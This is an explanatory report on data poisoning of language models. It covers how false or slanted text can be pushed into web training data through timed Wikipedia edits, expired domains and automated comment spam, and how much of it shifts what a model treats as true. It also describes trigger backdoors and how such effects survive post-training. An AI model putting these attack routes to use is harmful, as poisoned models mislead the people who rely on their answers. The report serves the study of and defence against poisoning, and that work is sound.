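# How Small Changes to Training Data Can Shift What an AI System Treats as True, and What That Does to News and Decisions

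## How a language model comes to give a fact as true

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots run on such models, as do many tools that summarise news or draft briefings. Developers fit a model to an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, rather than entering facts by hand. Its answers to factual questions follow from patterns in that text, so someone who slips in false statements or alters true ones may change what the model later gives as true. Researchers call this data poisoning when it is deliberate. The injected claim is the false statement the attacker wants the model to assert.

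How much text an attacker needs and how far the damage spreads depend on how models learn and on what we count as giving a fact as true. The second is less obvious than it sounds.

### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word or part of a rare name. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. Training makes "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is" because documents continue that way, and it would do the same for "Berlin" if documents continued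 with "Berlin" instead.

Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of a probability. A probability of 1 has a logarithm of 0, and lower probabilities have more negative logarithms. For example, the logarithm of 0.37 is about -1.0, and that of 0.25 is about -1.4. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability per token, which makes it easier to compare long and short answers.

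Training runs in stages, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the next-token exercise on web text and similar sources, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage taught the models to handle long documents. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so post-training teaches it to be a better one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts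 the post-training data for this family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining text. Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can also train it on new documents by next-token prediction, which is called continued pretraining.

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, but improvements in capability increasingly come from it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The difference in size also matters for security. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that companies often check their post-training data by hand, whereas nobody can verify trillions of tokens of web text. They also found that the effects of several kinds of poisoning in pretraining survive post-training.

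### Why repetition makes a statement likely

If training pushes the weights towards whatever the text contains, a model should give facts that appear often more reliably than facts that appear rarely. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about ten thousand.

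The group checked whether models do worse on rare facts simply because those facts are harder. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in models. The group then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost the most documents, which is good evidence that the model's accuracy depended on those documents. The document counts are rough, since in a hand check about 60% of the documents held at least some information relevant to the question.

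Those experiments concern how much text supports a fact. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines what happens when the text contradicts itself. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical text in which half of the worked solutions were wrong. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, models of roughly 400 million to 3 billion parameters (weights) assigned about 55 to 57% of the probability to the correct answer. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, that advantage vanished, and the correct answer received between 49 and 51%. The models' preference then depended on which answer was more frequent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

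Mistakes partly cancel out when they differ from one another, but not when the same falsehood is repeated in the same way. Poisoned text tends to be consistent because the attacker has one claim to plant. However, this result comes from one author's preprint on toy mathematics, and the percentages may not hold for commercial systems. The models also favored the truth over one false rule that was constructed differently, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain.

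Frequency is probably not the whole story either. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false statements cluster. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that registers one falsehood in a document can thus predict the rest of it better by expecting more of them, so next-token training can favour some internal signal for truth, even though nobody asked for one. (Events in news reports are only a rough stand-in for false claims on the web.)

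Any such signal seems unsteady. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of Olmo 3 and another open model from many points in pretraining. They showed each copy labeled claims that were obviously true or false, then asked it to judge surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The models kept switching between picking what is true and picking what merely sounds true, long after their scores on ordinary tests had settled.

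### What "treats as true" can mean

A model can treat a fact as true without holding beliefs in the way a person does. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does, and this report uses "treats as true" in the same sense. This definition is difficult to apply because several behaviours could count. A model may rank the true answer above the false one when a tester offers both, state the fact in its own prose without being asked for it, rely on the fact while working out something else, or keep to it when a user objects.

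Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built tests for most of these. They took a finished model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 40,000 machine-written documents that were written as if a false claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without ever asking about the temperature. To challenge the model, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue with it over four turns.

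Most of the planted claims passed both kinds of test, but claims that contradict basic knowledge were fragile. For example, one model was trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but picked out the law as the error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Whether the model treats the law as true therefore depends on the task.

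A model can also score the true answer above a false one and still write the false one. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, then compared the scores of the two candidate answers with what the models wrote. In three model families, some responses asserted the false capital although the true one scored higher. No response in those runs asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher. A tester who checked only which answer scored higher would therefore have passed some models that wrote the falsehood.

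### A number for the preference between two answers

A direct probe asks the model about the altered fact itself, or compares the probabilities it gives to the true and false answers. Tian and Rizoiu use a formula for the comparison. Let T be the mean log-probability per token of the true answer and F that of the false one. Then

preference for the false answer = exp(F) / (exp(T) + exp(F))

The function exp undoes the logarithm. The result lies between 0 and 1, and above 0.5 the false answer ranks first.

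Suppose that T is -1.0 and F is -1.4. Then exp(T) is about 0.37 and exp(F) is about 0.25, so the preference for the false answer is 0.25 divided by 0.61, or about 0.40, and the true answer ranks higher. If training on altered text then raises F to -0.9 and leaves T unchanged, the preference rises to about 0.525 and the false answer ranks higher. Only the gap between F and T matters, so lowering T by 0.5 instead would have the same effect.

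A half-point rise in F moves the preference by only about 12 percentage points. But F is an average over tokens, so if the false answer is three tokens long, the sum of its log-probabilities has risen by 1.5, and the model has become about four and a half times as likely to produce that exact string. The example also shows how much information a pass-or-fail test discards, since a rise in preference from 0.10 to 0.49 doesn't change the result.

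The formula compares only two named candidates, so a preference of 0.525 does not mean that the model will give the false answer 52.5% of the time. The model might refuse or give a third answer, and both candidates may be improbable. Such comparisons can also overstate how strongly the model favors the truth. If false statements in the training data take many forms, each form gets a small share of the probability, and the correct answer easily beats any one of them. Krestnikov measured this effect in models of 86 million parameters trained with random errors. The correct answer won 87.4% of comparisons with the particular error in the training data, but it held only 59.0% of the probability when compared with every error the generator could have produced. This distortion matters much less for a single injected claim repeated in the same form.

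### Poisoning with a trigger, without one, and through retrieval

Researchers studied poisoning before today's language models existed. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into two classes by drawing a boundary between them. They calculated where to place one mislabelled training example to do the most harm. Adding that example to 100 training images of handwritten digits raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They built on work from 2006 onwards that attacked systems for detecting anomalies. Their attack was meant to make the classifier less accurate overall, which its owner would have a fair chance of noticing.

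In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) targeted only a model's response to a chosen phrase. They added 50 examples to the about 67,000 used to train a model to label sentences as positive or negative. Afterwards, the model labelled 49% of negative test sentences about the film "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. The added examples did not contain the title, so searching the training data for it would not have found them. When the group trained a text-generating model with 150 examples concealed in the same way, nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative.

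In these attacks the phrase acts as a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that switches on the planted behaviour. Many later attacks use an odd string that no ordinary user would type, so a tester who does not know the string sees a normal model. Trigger-free poisoning needs no special phrase and takes effect whenever the topic comes up. Zhang and colleagues included an attack of this kind, in which planted dialogues taught models false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. Anyone who asks about the topic may get the false answer, so it can reach more users, but in principle any tester who thinks to ask can also find it. The distinction between the two kinds of attack is not perfectly sharp, since ordinary users also type film titles.

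False text can reach an answer without being in the training data. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages when a user asks a question and add them to the prompt. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so a false page stops influencing answers when the system stops fetching it. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers taken from misleading web sources. This was a failure of source selection that did not require poisoned training data.

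A false fact in the prompt and one learned in training may lead a model to give the same answer, but models treat the two differently. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the prompt of an unaltered model, Qwen3-8B. When the model accepted a false fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, and on simple questions it gave the fact as its own knowledge in only 9% of responses. Slocum and colleagues found that models with a false fact in the prompt used it in tasks but often abandoned it in debate, while models trained on the fact mostly maintained it. Both groups put the facts in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so their results are only an approximate guide to how a model treats a false fact on a web page.

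### What counts as a small change

Researchers call the amount of altered text the dose, which can be small as a count but large as a share of the training data, or the reverse. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on only 100 passages based on misleading Facebook posts, but those passages made up 1.76% of the tokens in that training run. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a much smaller share, 0.1%, but that is a billion tokens for every trillion, or nearly six billion in a pretraining run the size of Olmo 3's. "Small" can also mean hard to notice. The 50 examples in the James Bond experiment lowered the classifier's accuracy on other sentences from 94.8% to 94.7%, a drop its owner would be unlikely to investigate.

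For a factual claim, the amount of true text about the same fact may matter more than the other three quantities. Most of the trivia questions that Kandpal and colleagues examined had between a hundred and a hundred thousand relevant documents in the training data. If a hundred false documents were added, they would make up half of the relevant documents at the lower end of that range, but only about 0.1 percent at the upper end.

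## Measurements of how false text reaches training data

A hundred false documents about an obscure subject can affect a model only if they end up in its training data. Most poisoning experiments skip this step, because the researchers add the false text to the data themselves. An outsider has to get the text onto a web page that a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) will visit. The page then has to pass the filters that developers use to discard most of what crawlers collect.

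Many developers take their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive whose October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) explains that its crawler starts from a list of known domains (site names such as wikipedia.org) and explores outward. Common Crawl aims not to curate what it collects, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), so developers rely on filtered versions such as C4 and FineWeb.

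### Expired domains and timed edits

By 2023, hundreds of papers had examined how poisoned data affects a model, and most assumed that an attacker could get such data into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on datasets that people were using. A security conference published the paper in 2024.

The first weakness the group found concerns images. The makers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets the group examined. The group bought a few of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests.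 Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none, since the one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

This weakness does not apply directly to text, because Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, and buying a domain does not change the crawls it has already released.

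The second weakness does concern text. Developers train on Wikipedia dumps, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia released twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false statement inserted at a random time will probably be gone before the article is copied. But the copying follows a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to fall just before an article's turn. The dump would then keep the false version even if a volunteer corrected the live article minutes later.

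Without editing any articles, Carlini and colleagues used past Wikipedia dumps to estimate how well an attacker could predict when an article would be copied into a dump. The predictions were usually accurate to within about half an hour. From 18 months of edit history, they estimated that about 32% of reverted edits stay up for more than an hour. They calculated from these two estimates that an attacker could have modified 6.5% of the articles in a dump of English Wikipedia. Across the other languages they tested, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%.

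They call the 6.5% conservative because it assumes the least favourable timing within their margin of error and only one attempt per article. But it ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who vandalised articles in bulk, and they concede that these would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. The figure is therefore better read as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in a dump than as the share of the encyclopedia that someone could corrupt.

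Wikipedia also makes up less of the training data than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining collection for Olmo 3. For an obscure subject, though, the Wikipedia article may be one of the few documents about it.

### From a web comment to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied the rest of the web in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The attacker they consider owns no websites and does not know which pages a developer will use, but automatically posts comments on other people's pages, as spammers do. They estimated the chance that such an attempt puts a poisoned document in the training data by multiplying the chances of three steps.

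The page must first accept comments. The group scanned 181,857 pages from a single Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

The comment must then survive text extraction, in which software reduces a web page to plain text and removes menus and other clutter. Graf and colleagues took archived pages with comments, replaced the comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words, and ran the extraction software that the makers of Dolma 3 used. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

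Finally, the page must pass the filters, which the group also took from Dolma 3. Rule-based checks on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a classifier that scores quality kept 47.1% of what remained. The product of these shares is 5.5%. Over all three steps,

chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead and does not explain the difference.

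An attacker would get about 0.13% of the pages they try into the training data. Graf and colleagues use the example of 250 documents, which would require trying about 190,000 pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rule-based checks | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes the check for English | 40.4% | 540 |
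| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

Most of the 190,000 attempts fail immediately because the page has nowhere to post, so the attacker would place only about 6,500 comments, which automated posting could easily handle. The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues (2025), who planted behaviours that respond to a trigger. A false claim that true text contradicts may need a different number.

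Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is correct but a little misleading, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. The 190,000 pages are about one in 11,000 of the pages in the October 2026 crawl.

### How far to trust the estimate

There are several reasons to think that 0.13% is too high. The 3.4% counts pages on which comments appear, and many of those accept comments only from people with an account. In a separate count in the same paper, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or about 23%, were open to anyone. If that share held for the main sample, the attacker would need to try about 840,000 pages. (The two counts are hard to reconcile, because the second contains more pages with comments than the first contains pages of any kind.)

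The group posted comments only on its own test sites, to avoid harming real ones, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators. It is also based on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. In practice, the crawler would have to return after the comment appeared and before anyone deleted it.

The filters offer less protection than a pass rate of 5.5% suggests, because they reject most pages whatever the comments contain. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, a difference they did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on earlier attempts, but this did not significantly raise survival. Both findings make sense if the filters assess the page as a whole and a short comment hardly affects the result.

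Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to programmatic advertisements, which ad networks place on pages automatically, and found that these do not reach the extracted text. Of more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl's files, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement, because the crawler saves a page before the code that fetches the advertisement has run. When the group loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with frames whose contents stay separate from the page's text. The few slots with readable text contained automatic topic links or stray code, and nothing an advertiser had written.

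A later processing step could still remove poison from pages that pass the filters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose and train on the result, a kind of synthetic data. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase about 300 poisoned pages for each of four types of attack. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, and a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it removes odd strings but keeps plainly worded falsehoods. It therefore works fairly well against attacks that depend on an unusual trigger, but poorly against trigger-free poisoning.

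### Text that crawlers have already collected

There is some direct evidence that deliberately bad text from opponents of AI companies reaches training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. (This is a different group from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who studied whether poisoning survives post-training.) One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves them fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors.

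Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. The Nepenthes maze accounted for 495 of them and Poison Fountain for 14, of which four were text and ten were code.

Pages captured by Common Crawl may never reach training data, so the group also searched part of FineWeb, a dataset released for pretraining. They found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. The two crawls they searched had captured 36 pages of the maze. In a separate test, 3.0% of archived maze pages passed a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, which predicts that about one of the 36 pages would pass. That agreement is mildly reassuring about simulations like Graf and colleagues', but it rests on a single page, which contained gibberish rather than a believable false claim.

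Poison Fountain is a better test of how filters handle well-written falsehoods. Three annotators checked 158 of its text documents and found at least one error in about 70% and an invented fact in 42%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues then ran a larger sample of its text, along with some genuine technical documentation for comparison, through reconstructions of three public filtering pipelines.

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text that passed | Genuine technical documentation that passed |
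|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% |

None of the pipelines kept much more of the accurate text than of the poisoned text, and FineWeb's kept far more of the poisoned text. The group concludes that the filters respond to a document's format and never check whether its content is correct. The results were similar for code, where a public pipeline for programming data kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code.

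The estimate for comments also depends on the pipeline. Graf and colleagues got 5.5% using the filters of one open dataset, and the figure could be much lower or several times higher with another dataset's filters. Nobody outside the large laboratories can say which is closer to their practice, because AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they keep.

### Defences at the point of collection

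The clearest case of developers adopting a defence came after Carlini and colleagues warned about expired domains. Six of the image datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The group also added an option to the most popular download tool that compares the hashes and rejects images that do not match. This stops the attack but can also discard many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original files. Most of the mismatched images had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Three datasets that appeared after the warning had no hashes.

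For Wikipedia, the group proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each dump while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually reverse, compared with 50% for five minutes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Hashes cannot protect an ordinary web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with. Graf and colleagues propose three other measures for developers:

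- Extraction software could remove comments or put them through filters of their own.
- Filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- Developers could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments with more suspicion.

Each of these measures would discard some good text. On a discussion forum, the comments are the main content, and a comparison over time would flag honest new comments along with planted ones. The measures also target text on other people's sites, so they would do little about attackers who publish false articles on their own sites, as the operators of the pro-Russian Pravda network do.

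Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, or moderating comments. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a common program for running websites, on 85% of the pages with comments that they catalogued. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments in their tests, so changing those defaults might achieve more than any single developer's filter.

It is hard to tell whether language model developers use any of the three measures. Graf and colleagues write that current pipelines work mainly on whole documents and do not separate comments from the main text, but they tested only an open pipeline. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that some leading developers have publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. Such a filter might remove instructions for making weapons, but it would not be designed to remove a polite comment claiming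 that one car brand is more reliable than another. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking training text against fact-checkers' work and giving authoritative sources more weight on sensitive topics, but offers no evidence that developers do either.

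## Experiments that train models from scratch on partly false data

False text that gets past the filters ends up as a very small part of the training data. The most direct way to measure its effect is to pretrain one model with this text and another without it, then compare their answers. This is expensive because testing each amount of false text requires training a new model, so researchers use models much smaller than commercial ones and train them on less text. Retraining a finished model is cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn quite differently when the false text is present from the beginning.

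### Planting a preference between two names

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how comments reach training data, also trained models on such comments. The comments had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that gave various reasons for the preference, such as safety or cost. They put 40 of the questions and their answers in the training data and kept 20 for testing.

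The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on web text from Dolma 3. Each got about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on more text. The planted comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

To test each model, Graf and colleagues took a held-out answer that favoured the attacker's company, swapped the two names to make a second answer, and checked which answer the model rated as more probable. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's company about 50% of the time. Models trained without the planted comments did so 52 to 55% of the time.

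The table gives the increase in that score, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size. The "before" columns show the increase after pretraining alone, and the "after" columns show it after supervised fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% dose | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
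| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, even the smallest dose raised the preference at every model size, including by 11 points in the largest model. The highest dose raised it by about 20 points at every size, to between 71 and 74%. It is unclear why the scores level off so far below 100%. If a comment averages 50 tokens, the largest model had by then trained on about a million planted comments. There were only 40 different texts, so each must have appeared about 26,000 times.

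Which car maker is better is a matter of preference. Zhang and colleagues, from whom Graf and colleagues borrowed the three pairs, also planted claims that are plainly false. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. The poisoned dialogues covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The answers to the factual ones were always false, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

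For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with answers. The group trained on 40 and tested on the other 10, so the test measured whether the planted preference carried over to new wordings of the same comparison. The dialogues imitated the chat formats of five existing assistants, none of which matched the format the group later used in post-training.

After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues give no exact values for the increases, but they plot them on a bar chart whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the effect was moderate. They saw no clear relationship between the effect and model size.

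They also quote a response from a 7-billion-parameter model after all its post-training. Asked whether Texas is larger than California, the model answered no and gave areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. Texas is more than twice the size the model gave. A poisoned model can thus generate the falsehood in its own words and support it with false figures, but the group chose this response as an illustration and did not count how often the models produced others like it. Their measurements, like those of Graf and colleagues, compare the probabilities of two prepared answers.

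The models in this experiment were also weak. Zhang and colleagues trained them on about 5% of the text used to train the original models of this design, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A model that has barely learned a fact, such as the height of Everest, may be easier to mislead about it, so a fully trained model might better resist the same dose of false data.

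### How much of the shift survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues measured these preferences only after post-training, so their results cannot show how much of the original effect post-training removed. Graf and colleagues measured them before and after supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples, none of which contained planted text.

In the smallest model, fine-tuning left 7.4 of the 18.6 points that the highest dose had added, or about 40%. It left only 0.9 of 20.7 points in the 709-million-parameter model and 2.6 of 19.0, or about 14%, in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In that largest model, the dose hardly mattered after fine-tuning, since a hundred times as much planted text raised the final preference by 2.6 points instead of 2.3.

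Increases this small might be noise. Each score comes from 60 held-out questions, 20 for each pair of companies, and the table has no margins of error. All fifteen differences after fine-tuning are positive, which suggests that some of the effect survived. But the three results at each model size are compared with the same unpoisoned model, so if that model happened to score low, all three increases would look too large. A small lasting effect in the larger models is therefore plausible but not well established.

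The format of the planted text also affected how much of its effect survived fine-tuning in the largest model. The results in the table come from comments that labelled the question as a user's and the answer as an assistant's, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues repeated the highest dose with plain "Q" and "A" labels and with no labels. Before fine-tuning, all three formats added between 17 and 21 points at every model size. After fine-tuning, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, kept 2.2 points of the increase with the plain labels. With no labels it kept none, scoring 0.3 points below the unpoisoned model. Unlabelled text would be the easiest of the three to hide because it is the closest to an ordinary comment.

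The effect may fade for at least two reasons. Fine-tuning may weaken the association between, for example, Citroën and reliability. Or it may teach the model a new style of answering, so that the association stays in the weights but has little influence on the answers. The second explanation would fit the results for unlabelled text, which looks least like a chat. It would also mean that other prompts or further training might bring the preference back. The group cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it tested each fine-tuned model in only one chat format.

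The fading in larger models may not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that planted preferences persist in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, and a rise of two or three points could meet that definition. If the findings do conflict, Zhang and colleagues' dialogues, which used five different chat formats, may have carried over better to a chatbot, and the two groups' different post-training data may also have mattered. A higher dose is probably not the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' 100 comparisons appear to have shared one training run. Each would then have had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the data, the smallest share that Graf and colleagues tried.

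Whether poisoning survives also depends on what the attacker plants. Zhang and colleagues trained other models to write gibberish when a trigger appeared in the prompt. After both stages of post-training, some of these models still did so for up to 100% of prompts. The group also tried to plant a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, but the models could not produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so post-training had no such behavior to remove.

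Neither group used reinforcement learning, which developers now apply after the other two stages. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how the full post-training of a commercial assistant would affect a planted claim.

### What 250 documents can do

The most striking result about the dose comes from an experiment with a trigger, in which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got half or twice that amount. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the pretraining text for Olmo 3 but more than twice what Zhang and colleagues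 used.

The group scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears in its prompt and then produces gibberish.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which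 would make larger models harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the pattern holds for another behaviour. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. It made little difference whether the poison was added a quarter of the way through pretraining or almost at the end. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples before the German trigger worked more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

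None of this shows that 250 documents can change what a model treats as true. The trigger string does not occur in ordinary text, so adding clean documents does not train the model to respond to it differently. A false height for Mount Everest, by contrast, competes with every page that gives the correct one. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

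The estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages was based on a target of 250 documents. Graf and colleagues' training runs suggest that a slanted claim would take many more documents. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments come to 12,500 tokens, while the smallest dose they gave their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At the same success rate, planting that many comments would require trying about 8 million pages. After fine-tuning, that dose had raised the preference by only 2.3 points.

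It is also uncertain whether the planted gibberish would survive in a finished assistant, since Souly and colleagues did not put those models through realistic post-training. When they tested the German trigger, further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. Fine-tuning on examples in which a German question receives an English answer worked much faster, bringing the trigger's success rate close to zero in Pythia. About 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-Turbo. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who does not know which false claim someone has planted cannot write equivalent examples.

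### Comparing the doses

In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, at a share as small as Graf and colleagues' lowest dose. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, summarizes the study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false text made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

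Testers write adversarial prompts to provoke bad answers, so this figure does not show how often a patient with an ordinary question would get harmful advice. The review also leaves unclear whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, which could be very different. The unchanged scores on general language tests are easier to interpret, because those tests cover many subjects and false statements about a few medical topics need not affect them.

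The next table compares the main doses. Each token count for Graf and colleagues is the share multiplied by the length of the training run.

| Study and model | What the text planted | Share of training data | Planted tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 100 comparisons, no trigger | 0.1% in total, about 0.001% each | 100 million in total | Preference for the planted answers rose, measured after post-training |
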